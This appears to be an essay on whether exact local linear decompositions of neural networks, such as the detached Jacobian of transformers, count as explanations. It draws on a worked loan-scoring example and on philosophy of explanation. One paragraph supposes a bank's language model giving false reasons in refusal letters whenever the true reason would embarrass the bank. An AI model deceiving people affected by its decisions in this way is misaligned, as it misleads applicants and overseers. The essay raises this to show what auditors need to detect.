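# When does an exact local decomposition of a neural network count as explaining it?

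## What is to be explained, and what does an overseer need from an explanation?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm changes those numbers little by little until the network does well on examples. Nobody writes down how the network should do its task, and its makers often cannot say why it gives a particular answer. One response to this problem is an exact local decomposition, which rewrites the network's output on one input as a sum of linear contributions from the parts of that input. The sum equals the output up to rounding error. Whether it also explains the output depends on what an explanation has to do, which philosophers of science have debated since the late 1940s.

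Exactness alone does not make a description an explanation. Anyone with a network's files already has an exact description of it, since they can read every number and recompute any output. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) granted that this description is complete, but said that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how the processing works. They attributed the difficulty to size. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found a comparably short way to judge a position in Go, and Lillicrap and Kording expected networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress.

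Neuroscientists had faced the same puzzle. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) described a hypothetical science that could measure everything in a neural circuit. Researchers already had all of this information for artificial networks, including every connection and the whole training history, but they still did not understand those networks and had no benchmark for telling when they did.

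The complaint is still current. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported that the people building leading AI systems admit they do not fully understand them. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that networks may be more orderly than they look. He cited a neuron that had seemed to respond to both cars and cats but turned out to respond to a V shape common to both. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That figure can only be rough, since there is no agreed benchmark, but it suggests that specialists still see a wide gap between having full access to a network and understanding it.

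### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. In the simplest case, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. The weights are set during training and stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally for a particular input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in a network for images, early layers may pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces.

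A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that the layers can process, in a table. Most leading models also use attention, which means that for each token the network computes how strongly to weigh other tokens. The network computes these attention weights afresh for every input, unlike its ordinary weights. The model then outputs a probability for each possible next token.

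A function *f* is linear if *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) and *f*(*cx*) = *c f*(*x*) for any number *c*. In plain terms, as Páez writes in *Axe the X in XAI*, doubling an input doubles the output, and the effect of each input does not depend on the others. Multiplying by fixed weights and adding is linear, and a stack of layers that did only this would be equivalent to a single linear function, so networks put nonlinear steps between them. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is nonlinear because ReLU(3) + ReLU(−3) is 3, while ReLU(3 − 3) is 0. Attention is also nonlinear, because it multiplies activations by factors that depend on the same input.

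It is therefore surprising that a linear rewriting exists, but *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) reports one for each input sequence, with the language model's output unchanged. Each rewriting is point-exact, meaning it is correct only at the input it was derived from.

### Four things one may want explained

Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum, and the statements that explain it the explanans. Páez identifies two explananda in machine learning: a single prediction and the whole function that the trained network computes. An overseer needs a finer division, into one output, a contrast, a pattern over many inputs and a standing disposition.

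Suppose a bank's network scores loan applicants on two numbers, income and debt, and the bank refuses anyone with a score below zero. With both amounts in thousands, the network computes

score = *m* × income − 0.25 × debt, where *m* = 0.2 − 0.005 × debt.

Debt lowers the score both directly and by shrinking the multiplier on income. An applicant earns 40,000 and owes 20,000. Her multiplier is 0.1, so income contributes +4 and debt contributes −5. Her score is −1, and the bank refuses her.

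She scored −1 because +4 and −5 add up to −1. As an account of that one output, the list is exact and complete.

She is more likely to ask why the bank refused her instead of approving her. The contrast in her question determines which facts matter. In an example from *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, someone who asks why Alex, as opposed to somebody else, ate the cake wants to hear about differences between people, not between foods. Similarly, the applicant wants to know how her case differs from one that the bank would have approved. If she relies on the list, she will keep the multiplier at 0.1 and conclude that she must reduce her debt to 16,000, where +4 from income and −4 from debt cancel. In fact 17,000 is low enough, because at that debt the multiplier rises to 0.115, income contributes 4.6, and the score is +0.35. She could get the right answer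 from the full formula, but for a real network that formula has billions of terms.

The list also doesn't show the pattern over many applicants. Another applicant with the same income and a debt of 10,000 has a multiplier of 0.15, so their income adds six points rather than four. Other patterns concern whole populations, such as whether the bank refuses people from one district more often than their finances warrant. Even a correct list for every applicant would not answer that until somebody compared the lists.

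Suppose the bank also uses a language model to write its refusal letters. An auditor may want to know whether the model tends to deceive, say by giving a false reason whenever the true one would embarrass the bank. This tendency is a disposition: it concerns what the model would do under certain conditions, even if they never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Every letter so far may be honest only because no embarrassing case has come up, so the auditor couldn't determine whether the model tends to deceive even from a perfect account of how it wrote those letters.

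With a language model, "one output" can mean a single next-token prediction or a whole text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, from the system around it, which picks tokens, calls tools and acts. If the system writes a 300-token letter, an overseer is usually concerned with the whole letter, but it comes from 300 predictions, each with its own decomposition.

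### Three tests, and the tasks behind them

An overseer is a person or body that must judge whether a network is safe to use, or correct it, or stop it. What an overseer needs from an explanation depends on the job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation depends on its intended use, since a rough intervention can be based on a coarser explanation than a performance guarantee can. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on a survey of the people who ask for explanations: developers want to verify and improve a model, people affected by its decisions want fairness, and regulators want accountability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), which is about the reasoning that models write out before they answer, also argues that different oversight questions require different evidence.

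When a reviewer investigates a single incident, there is only one narrow event to explain, which suits a local account. But the reviewer wants to know what would have prevented the incident, and so needs an account with counterfactual reach, which is the range of "what if this had been different?" questions that it answers correctly. The loan list had little counterfactual reach, since it was wrong about a debt of 17,000.

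Predicting behaviour on new inputs requires generality, the range of actual cases that a single account covers. Computing an exact local decomposition for an input requires first running the network on that input, which already gives the output an overseer wanted to predict. An account can also be general without having counterfactual reach. Suppose that every applicant whom the bank refused last year lived north of the river. That statement covers all the refusals, but the network does not take addresses as input, so moving south would not help anyone get a loan.

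Approving a release is the hardest of these jobs, because the approver is responsible for how the model behaves on inputs that nobody has seen yet. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-deployment tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice because they miss much of the complexity of real tasks. That finding concerns usefulness, but the same reason gives an approver cause to be careful about safety tests. If the developer publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall the copies. An approver therefore needs an account that has generality and counterfactual reach, and must also understand it well enough to reason with it. On one view that Páez adopts, to understand something is to be able to say correctly what would happen if things were different. This is a person's ability, so an account may contain every answer and still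 fail to provide understanding because nobody can extract the answers. *GFGE* (2026) similarly separates what an analyst can inspect from what a recipient can understand, and warns that neither guarantees that an account is faithful to the model.

Doing better on one test can mean doing worse on another. In *Explanatory Power*, Saatsi (2022) distinguishes how much true explanatory information an account contains from how much understanding people can gain from it, and argues that either can to some extent increase while the other decreases. Adding correct detail may not improve anyone's understanding. Physicists idealise because a deliberate distortion may make the remaining true information easier to use.

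However, a simplified explanation can become much less accurate when the mix of cases changes, and *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a lower bound on the added error. Suppose a simple rule imitates the bank's network, and on the usual mix of applicants its loss, a measure of error, differs from the network's by at most ε₀. In some rare group, the rule's loss is higher than the network's by δ. If that group grows to a share λ of all applicants, the rule's extra loss is at least λδ − ε₀. With the invented figures ε₀ = 0.01, δ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the extra loss is at least 0.09, nine times the largest possible gap on the usual mix. The argument depends on such a group existing, which is very probable for any rule much simpler than the network.

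Páez quotes a blunter version from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation completely faithful to what a model computes would equal the model, so explanations must be wrong somewhere. An exact local decomposition avoids this problem by giving up generality. It covers a single input, for which it can be completely faithful while listing far fewer contributions than the network has weights.

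Philosophers disagree about what it means to fail one of these tests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation*, most models of explanation allow that claims can be true, accurate and well supported and yet explain nothing that a typical inquirer wants explained. Philosophers disagree about what else is needed, most sharply about understanding. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) hold that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is. Their example is an 18-layer network that grades breast density in mammograms. On their view, listing its weights, its architecture and the numbers that encode one image, and deducing the classification from them, explains the classification, however little anyone understands the list. They accept that understanding requires an explanation, but point out that this does not mean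 an account must be understood to explain. Páez replies that their thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever in fact produced the output, and false if it means a true account that somebody can always supply. He would make understanding the goal and stop worrying about the word "explanation". Fleisher likewise treats understanding as the fundamental concept.

Opinion is similarly divided on whether an explanation must be general. For the philosopher Philip Kitcher, as Páez summarises him, to explain is to give a unified account of a range of phenomena, so generality is part of the definition. Erasmus and Brunet have defended the view that complexity makes no difference to explanation against an objection along these lines. Those who value generality also disagree among themselves. In *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Clarke finds that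 philosophers who praise abstract explanations have four different kinds of abstractness in mind.

Counterfactual reach is probably the strongest candidate for a condition on explanation itself. Saatsi is sympathetic to the view that explanatory information is simply information about how one thing would vary with another, in which case an account with no reach would explain nothing. Erasmus and colleagues resist even this condition, arguing that asking for "deeper" explanations brings in the inquirer's preferences.

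The choice of definition has legal consequences. Yao notes that scholars have debated whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, and that the answer depends on which kind of explanation the law requires. If a correct deduction of the score were enough, the bank could meet its duty by sending its applicant the figures +4 and −5, and she would pay off at least 1,000 more than she needed to.

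## How can a nonlinear network be written exactly as a linear map for one input?

The bank's figures of +4 and −5 come from fixing the multiplier on income at 0.1, its value for that one applicant. With the multiplier fixed, the score is linear in income and debt. The multiplier is a gate, an input-dependent factor that sets how strongly a signal passes. Larger networks contain many gates, and fixing all of them at their values for one input turns the network into a linear map. The kind of gate determines how far that map remains correct for other inputs.

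### ReLU networks

ReLU multiplies positive numbers by 1 and negative numbers by 0, so each ReLU unit in a network is either on or off for a given input. With the pattern of on and off units fixed, the network only multiplies by weights and adds.

A network with two inputs and three ReLU units can return the larger of the two inputs:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) − ReLU(−*x*₂)

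The formula combines two identities that appear in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026): max(*s*, *t*) = *t* + ReLU(*s* − *t*), and *t* = ReLU(*t*) − ReLU(−*t*). The second identity is necessary because every signal has to pass through a ReLU unit, which would output zero whenever *x*₂ is negative. One unit therefore carries *x*₂ when it is positive, and another when it is negative.

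At the input (3, 1), the three units receive 2, 1 and −1, so the first two are on and the third is off. Dropping the third unit and removing ReLU from the other two leaves (*x*₁ − *x*₂) + *x*₂, which equals *x*₁. The local map is therefore (1, 0). It gives the correct output, 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, with the first input contributing 3 and the second contributing 0. At (1, 3), the units receive −2, 3 and −3, so only the second is on. The formula reduces to *x*₂, and the local map is (0, 1), which again gives 3.

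Different patterns can produce the same map. At (3, −1) the first and third units are on, but the formula still reduces to *x*₁. Three units could form eight patterns, but here the second and third are never on together, and only four patterns occur away from the boundary lines. These four patterns produce only two different maps.

The same calculation works in general. Let *W*₁ and *W*₂ be the weights of two layers, and let *b*₁ and *b*₂ be the constants that the layers add, known as biases. Let *D* be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Then

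*f*(*x*) = *W*₂*D*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*W*₂*DW*₁)*x* + (*W*₂*Db*₁ + *b*₂).

The example network has no biases, *W*₁ has the rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and *W*₂ is (1, 1, −1). At (3, 1), the diagonal of *D* is (1, 1, 0), and *W*₂*DW*₁ equals (1, 0), as before. A deeper network only adds more matrices to the product. If the network has biases, the result is an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant.

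The map (1, 0) is also correct for many inputs other than (3, 1). Each unit's setting amounts to one linear inequality, such as *x*₁ − *x*₂ > 0 for the first unit. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a flat-sided region called a polytope, and *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019) proves that the network is linear throughout it. At (5, 2), the map correctly returns 5. It fails only when the input is in a region with a different map, such as at (1, 3), where it returns 1 instead of 3. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses this fact to explain a whole network by rewriting it as a set of linear classifiers, one per polytope, which together are mathematically equivalent to the network.

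In practice, researchers find the local map by differentiation. The Jacobian *J*(*x*) is the matrix of a function's partial derivatives, which measure how fast each output changes with each input. Inside a region a ReLU network is affine, and its Jacobian is the matrix *W*₂*DW*₁. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019) proved in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* that a ReLU network without biases also scales with its input, so *f*(*αx*) = *αf*(*x*) for every *α* ≥ 0. For instance, the three-unit network outputs the larger of its two inputs, so doubling both inputs doubles the output. Differentiating both sides of the equation with respect to *α* and then setting *α* to 1 gives *J*(*x*)*x* = *f*(*x*), with no constant term.

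### Three kinds of gate in a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention with layers of ordinary units. Their output does not scale with their input as a bias-free ReLU network's does, so the Jacobian alone will not reproduce it. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that in many models with published weights, every operation has the form *A*(*x*)·*x*, where the matrix *A*(*x*) depends on the input. Holding *A*(*x*) at its value for one input leaves a linear operation with the same output for that input. Three kinds of operation need their matrix held fixed in this way.

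One nonlinear operation is normalisation, which keeps activations at a similar size from layer to layer. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a list of numbers by their root mean square. For the list (3, 4), the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/2), or about 3.54, so the output is about (0.85, 1.13). RMSNorm is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the input. Fixing the divisor at its value for this list makes the operation linear and gives the same output for the list.

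The activation functions come next, and they have the same role as ReLU in simpler networks. One is Swish, *x* × sigmoid(*x*), where the sigmoid is a gate that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At *x* = 2 the sigmoid is 0.881, so the output is 2 × 0.881 = 1.762. Holding the gate at 0.881 makes Swish multiplication by 0.881, which is linear and still turns 2 into 1.762. GELU, which Google's Gemma 3 models use, is also *x* times a smooth gate.

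Meta's Llama 3 models use a variant called SwiGLU, which multiplies Swish(*Wx*) by *Zx*, where *W* and *Z* are fixed weight matrices. Golden holds Swish(*Wx*) fixed and keeps *Zx* as the linear part. If *Wx* is 2 and *Zx* is 3, Swish(*Wx*) is fixed at 1.762, and the full output, 1.762 × 3 ≈ 5.285, is a fixed multiple of *Zx*.

Attention, the third nonlinear operation, computes a weighted sum for each token, Σ *αᵢVxᵢ*, where *xᵢ* is the list of numbers for token *i*, *V* is a fixed matrix and *αᵢ* is the attention weight. The weights come from softmax, a function that turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If two tokens have values of 4 and 8 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the output is 5. With the weights held fixed, the sum is linear in the values, and the two tokens contribute 3 and 2.

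Once all of these gates are constants, each layer is a matrix, and the layers multiply and add up to a single linear expression for the whole model:

*y* = *J*₁*x*₁ + *J*₂*x*₂ + … + *Jₖxₖ*

Here *x*₁ to *xₖ* are the embeddings of the input tokens, and *y* is the output embedding, the list of numbers the model uses to score each possible next token. The matrices *J*₁ to *Jₖ* make up the detached Jacobian. The name comes from "detach", a command in the neural network library PyTorch that makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. The command doesn't change the model's output. The method needs no further training, but it requires the model's layers to have no biases, which is true of many open models.

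Each matrix multiplies the embedding of only one token, but its entries depend on the whole input because the gates depend on it. The same first word therefore gets a different matrix when the rest of the sentence changes. In Llama 3.2 3B, a model with about three billion weights, each embedding has 3,072 numbers, so each token's matrix has more than nine million entries.

### Why the ordinary Jacobian does not work

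The ordinary Jacobian *J* describes the effect of a small change *δ* in the input *h*, where *f*(*h* + *δ*) is approximately *f*(*h*) + *Jδ* (*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, 2026). It doesn't break *f*(*h*) itself down into parts.

The slope of Swish at *x* = 2 is 1.091, because increasing *x* also increases the gate value. Multiplying this slope by the input gives 2.182, but the correct output is 1.762. If the input rises to 2.1, the output rises by 0.109, as the slope predicts. The detached version, which holds the gate at 0.881, gives the correct output at 2 but predicts a rise of only 0.088.

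Doubling every number in RMSNorm's input also doubles the root mean square, so the output stays the same, and the ordinary Jacobian times the input is zero rather than the output. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the full Jacobian of an attention layer. One part is a token's effect through a fixed attention weight. The detached Jacobian omits another part, which arises because changing the token also changes the attention weights.

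### Correct in a region or correct at a point

ReLU's gate is exactly 1 at both *x* = 2 and *x* = 2.1, while Swish's gate rises from 0.881 to 0.891 and differs at every input. A decomposition of a ReLU network is therefore region-exact, meaning it is correct for every input in a region around the one it came from. A decomposition of a transformer is only point-exact. Replacing Swish with ReLU would not change this, because the attention weights and the root mean square would still vary smoothly with the input.

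*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, the revised version of Golden's paper, calls the mapping from input to output pointwise linear and states that it "is not piecewise linear". The first version used the phrase "locally linear", which readers could easily take to mean linear in a neighbourhood, although it also noted that the reconstruction held only at the input itself.

An exact match at a single point is weaker evidence than one that holds throughout a region. A map that is correct throughout a region can be tested on every input there, whereas many different matrices would turn a single input into the same output. The detached Jacobian differs from those other matrices because it is built from the model's own weights and the gate values the model computed.

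### Golden's measurements

Golden checked the method by multiplying the matrices by the embeddings and comparing the result with the model's output embedding. The main results cover models of up to 14 billion weights from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. Golden also demonstrated the method on Phi 4, OLMo 2, a Mistral model and a version of Qwen 3 trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The largest model in the first version of the paper was a compressed Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights.

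*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* reports a relative error below 10⁻¹³ in double precision, which stores about 16 significant digits. In the paper's first version, Golden found errors of about 10⁻⁶ in single precision and 10⁻³ in half precision. This pattern is good evidence that the remaining error is only rounding, because the error of an approximate method would stop shrinking at some point as precision increased. The ordinary Jacobian produced numbers very far from the model's output.

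The derivation already implies an exact match, so the measurements mainly confirm that the code holds the right quantities fixed. They aren't separate evidence that the model really works linearly.

The calculation is practical for short inputs. For eight tokens, computing the full set of matrices took about 10 seconds on Llama 3.2 3B and 20 seconds on Qwen 3 14B. For longer inputs, Golden used a faster method that finds only the leading parts of each matrix, so the reconstruction is no longer exact. On Gemma 3 4B, this method handled up to 100 tokens with 16 parts per matrix, but only one part per matrix for the longest input tested, which was just over 400 tokens. Nearly all of the decompositions for the bank's refusal letter would involve inputs much longer than eight tokens.

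### Reading the matrices

Nine million numbers are too many to read, so Golden broke each matrix down with a singular value decomposition, a standard technique that writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece takes the input's component along one direction (the right singular vector), multiplies it by a number (the singular value), and scales a second direction (the left singular vector) by the result. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, the sum of their pieces approximates the matrix.

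Golden found this, and the revised paper measures it with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. A matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, so it is nearly a single piece. Over 100 short phrases, the stable rank for the first token averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The directions can also be matched with words, because embeddings and output scores both correspond to tokens. Golden's main example is the unfinished sentence "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most". The leading left singular vectors decode to plausible next words, including "most" and "first". The right singular vectors decode to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with words with no clear relation to the sentence.

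Golden also decomposed the output of each layer separately for Qwen 3 14B, which continues the same sentence with "only". The decoded words are unintelligible in the early layers, but from about layer 25 they include "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" becomes prominent later. Golden points out that places with notable bridges appear in the final layers. The lists do contain Memphis and Mississippi, but "Saddam" and "Elvis" appear a few layers earlier, so a reader looking for a theme has some freedom in choosing which words to count.

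The comparison between models is based on similar readings of the 100 phrases. In 38 of them, Qwen's secondary vectors contained related words in other languages, mostly Chinese. For "The broken", these included the Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. Golden also describes Llama's secondary vectors as more abstract and Qwen's as more concrete, but only 14 of the 100 phrases showed this contrast, which is weak evidence of a general difference. The paper says its analysis "covers a limited range of examples".

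These readings are approximate. The sum is exact only when it includes every piece of every matrix, but the words come from the few largest pieces, each reduced to its closest tokens. A small piece can also matter more than its singular value indicates if the input points strongly in its direction and hardly at all in the direction of the largest piece. Golden has some further evidence that the matrices carry meaning, from a test that used them to steer a model's text on new inputs.

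### Earlier and related methods

The approach began with images, when Mohan and colleagues removed the biases from networks that clean up noisy photographs. The networks then worked on images with far more noise than those used in training. One trained on noise levels of up to 10, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 255, still worked well at 90. The researchers could also read the local map directly, since each cleaned pixel was a weighted average of the noisy pixels around it, and the area of averaging stretched along smooth surfaces and stopped at edges. A language model's map is harder to read because its input directions represent words in the prompt while its output directions represent possible next words.

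Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to language models as a thought experiment in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If you run the model once, record its attention weights, and run it again with attention frozen at those values, the scores for the next token become a linear function of the input tokens. They studied small transformers with only attention layers and set normalisation aside. The MLP layers they left out hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's weights.

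In *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, Oh and Schuler (2023) included those layers by replacing each activation function with its tangent line. If their model had used Swish, an input of 2 would give 1.091 × 2 − 0.420, again 1.762. The −0.420 joins the model's biases in a separate term that belongs to no token, so the contributions differ from those in Golden's method even though the output is the same. Oh and Schuler removed one token's contribution at a time from the scores and recorded how much the probability of the next word fell. They concluded that the models they studied rely mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammar.

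*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) handles the units in a third way. It keeps each unit's output as it is and divides it among the tokens by applying a softmax to scores for how strongly each token's part of the signal matches the unit. The shares add up to the correct output, but the result is no longer a linear map. If one token's score is 2 and another's is 0, the second still receives 12 per cent of the unit's output, although it did nothing to activate the unit.

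Relevance propagation, an older family of methods, passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs of each unit in proportion to their contributions. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), some versions for transformers hold the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, while another, AttnLRP, also propagates through the softmax. *RelP* (2025) treats Swish as Golden does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies this approach to units that multiply two signals, as SwiGLU does. It freezes only the sigmoid and lets both signals vary. Each signal would then receive credit for the whole product, so the method halves the credit to keep the total correct. In the earlier example, *Wx* and *Zx* would each carry 2.64 of the 5.285, whereas Golden's method sends all of it through *Zx*.

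| Work | What it holds fixed | Is the sum exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Mohan and colleagues | On-off pattern of the ReLU units | Yes, throughout a region |
| Elhage and colleagues | Attention weights | Yes, at one input, for attention-only models without normalisation |
| Oh and Schuler | Attention weights, normalisation denominators, tangent lines of the activation functions | Yes, at one input, with a separate bias term |
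| Golden | Attention weights, normalisation denominators, activation gates | Yes, at one input, for models without biases |
| Hong and colleagues | Attention weights, normalisation denominators, unit outputs | Yes, at one input, but the softmax shares are not linear |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | Attention weights, normalisation denominators, the sigmoid in each gated unit | Yes, at one input, with the halving rule |

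The methods for language models in the table divide up activations or scores, not probabilities. Turning scores into probabilities takes another softmax, so contributions that add up to a token's score do not add up to its probability. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the probability exactly, but among the model's layers instead of the input tokens.

Another option is to change the network so that its local map is easier to interpret. *B-cos LM* (2025) adapts existing language models so that they have no biases and every component is linear once its input-dependent weights are fixed. Training aligns these networks' weights with the inputs they respond to, so the local map shows which patterns the network has learned. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that a ReLU network can be rewritten similarly, but that its local weights do not in general have this meaning.

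## Does deducing the output from the decomposition explain it?

Golden wrote in an online post that for certain networks the Jacobian shows precisely how the network arrives at its result on a given input. One way to test this claim to explain the output is to apply the oldest modern account of explanation, under which explaining a fact means deducing it from a general law. An exact local decomposition certainly lets us deduce the output, but it is much less clear that the deduction uses a general law.

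### The deductive-nomological model

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) sets out the deductive-nomological model of explanation ("nomological" roughly means "lawful"). One of its examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops a little and then rises quickly. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first and widens the tube. It rises once the mercury warms up, because mercury expands more than glass does. This explanation combines particular facts, such as the thermometer being in hot water, with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat. Together, these facts and laws entail that the mercury will drop and then rise.

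Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions:

- The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
- The explanans contains at least one general law, and the deduction needs it.
- The explanans has empirical content, so observation or experiment could in principle test it.
- Every sentence in the explanans is true.

They also held that explanation and prediction have the same form. If the premises explain a fact, anyone who had known them in time could have predicted it.

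For the network that returns the larger of its two inputs, the decomposition at (3, 1) becomes this argument:

1. The input is (3, 1).
2. The output is 1 × *x*₁ + 0 × *x*₂.
3. Therefore, the output is 3.

For a language model, premise 1 lists the input embeddings, premise 2 contains the detached Jacobian, and the conclusion is the output embedding. The deduction is valid up to rounding error, and anyone can check the premises by running the model. The condition about laws still needs to be checked.

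If premise 2 is about every input, it has the form of a law but is false, since the output at (1, 3) is 3, not 1. If it is only about this input, it is true but no more general than the conclusion. For a ReLU network, the premise can instead cover a region of inputs. It can say that the output is *x*₁ whenever *x*₁ is larger than *x*₂, which is both true and general. A transformer has no such region, so a premise based on its detached Jacobian is either a false generalisation or a true statement about one input.

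Rewording a statement about a single case as a universal statement does not make it a law. Hempel and Oppenheim discuss the sentence "All uranic objects are spherical", where "uranic" means being the planet Uranus. By definition, this sentence can apply to only one thing, despite its universal form. They also required that a law not be equivalent to a statement about particular named things. "For every input identical to this one, the output is *Jx*" fails that requirement, so on their definitions a point-exact map is not a law of any kind.

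A statement about one prompt covers many runs of the model, since people can enter the same prompt many times. But "whenever anyone enters this prompt, the model produces this output embedding" covers exactly the same runs without mentioning a matrix.

Some older AI systems fit the model better. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) describes MYCIN, a program that applied inference rules to help doctors choose antimicrobial drugs and could show them its reasoning. Such a rule applies to any patient who meets its conditions, so a doctor who sees the rule behind one recommendation also learns something about other patients.

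### Why a valid deduction is easy to get

For any function *f* and any nonzero input *x*, the matrix

*M* = *f*(*x*)*x*ᵀ / |*x*|²

reproduces the output exactly. Here *x*ᵀ is the input written as a row, and |*x*|² is the sum of the squares of its entries. Since *x*ᵀ*x* = |*x*|², multiplying *M* by *x* gives *f*(*x*).

In the larger-of-two network at (3, 1), *f*(*x*) is 3 and |*x*|² is 10, so *M* is (0.9, 0.3), and 0.9 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3. The map (0, 3) also gives 3, as does every map (*a*, *b*) with 3*a* + *b* = 3. The inputs' contributions differ widely between these maps. With (1, 0) the whole output comes from the first input, with (0, 3) it all comes from the second, and with (0.9, 0.3) the first contributes 2.7 and the second 0.3.

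In larger models, far more of the combined matrix's entries can be chosen freely. The embeddings of eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B contain 24,576 numbers in total, so each row of the matrix has 24,576 entries. A row has to satisfy only one equation to reproduce one number of the output, which leaves 24,575 of those entries free.

The formula for *M* works for any function, but nobody can write *M* down without already knowing *f*(*x*). Hempel and Oppenheim found that a first version of their definition of explanation allowed a similar trick. It starts with any law, such as "All metals are good conductors of heat", and any unrelated fact, such as "Mount Everest is snowcapped", and adds the premise "If the Eiffel Tower conforms to this law, Mount Everest is snowcapped". This premise is true because its second half is true, and together with the law it entails that Everest is snowcapped. But anyone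 who accepts the law can verify the premise only by verifying that Everest is snowcapped. Hempel and Oppenheim therefore required that an explanation's particular premises be verifiable without verifying the fact being explained.

In *Hempel and Oppenheim on explanation*, Eberle, Kaplan and Montague (1961) proved theorems showing roughly that, even on the repaired definition, almost any theory could explain almost any particular fact. Kim then proposed two further conditions, but *Kim on deductive explanation* (1970) showed that the definition still allowed a very similar trick. These results concern the formal definition, not the four general conditions, but they suggest that logical form alone won't distinguish explanations from tricks.

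The verification requirement at least separates the detached Jacobian from *M*. At (3, 1), anyone can calculate the detached Jacobian, (1, 0), by working out which units are on and multiplying the weights, without knowing the output. To calculate *M*, (0.9, 0.3), they would first have to know that the output is 3. Golden's matrices can also be calculated without knowing the output.

### Principled methods also disagree

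Even with tricks excluded, there is no single correct decomposition whenever a network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. In the bank's formula, the multiplier on income depends on debt, so the score includes the product −0.005 × income × debt. For the applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, the score is 8 − 4 − 5 = −1. The 8 comes from income alone, the −5 from debt alone, and the −4 from the two together. Whoever decomposes the score has to decide how to attribute the −4.

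| What is held fixed in the product | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Income | +8 | −9 | −1 |
| Neither, with the credit split equally | +6 | −7 | −1 |

The +4 and −5 on the bank's list come from holding debt fixed. But the bank could have written its formula as 0.2 × income − *n* × debt, where *n* = 0.25 + 0.005 × income, and every applicant would get the same score. The gate *n* would then multiply debt, and holding *n* fixed would give +8 and −9. The contributions therefore depend on how someone wrote the function as well as on what it computes.

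SwiGLU has the same structure. Golden attributes the output entirely to *Zx*, but one could equally hold *Zx* and the sigmoid fixed and attribute it all to *Wx*, or split it between them, and the sum would still be exact. If *Wx* depends mainly on one word in the prompt and *Zx* on another, these choices will attribute the output to different words. Golden fixes Swish because it is the nonlinear factor, and fixing it leaves a linear one. That is a good reason for someone who wants a linear map, but it isn't evidence that *Zx* was responsible for the output.

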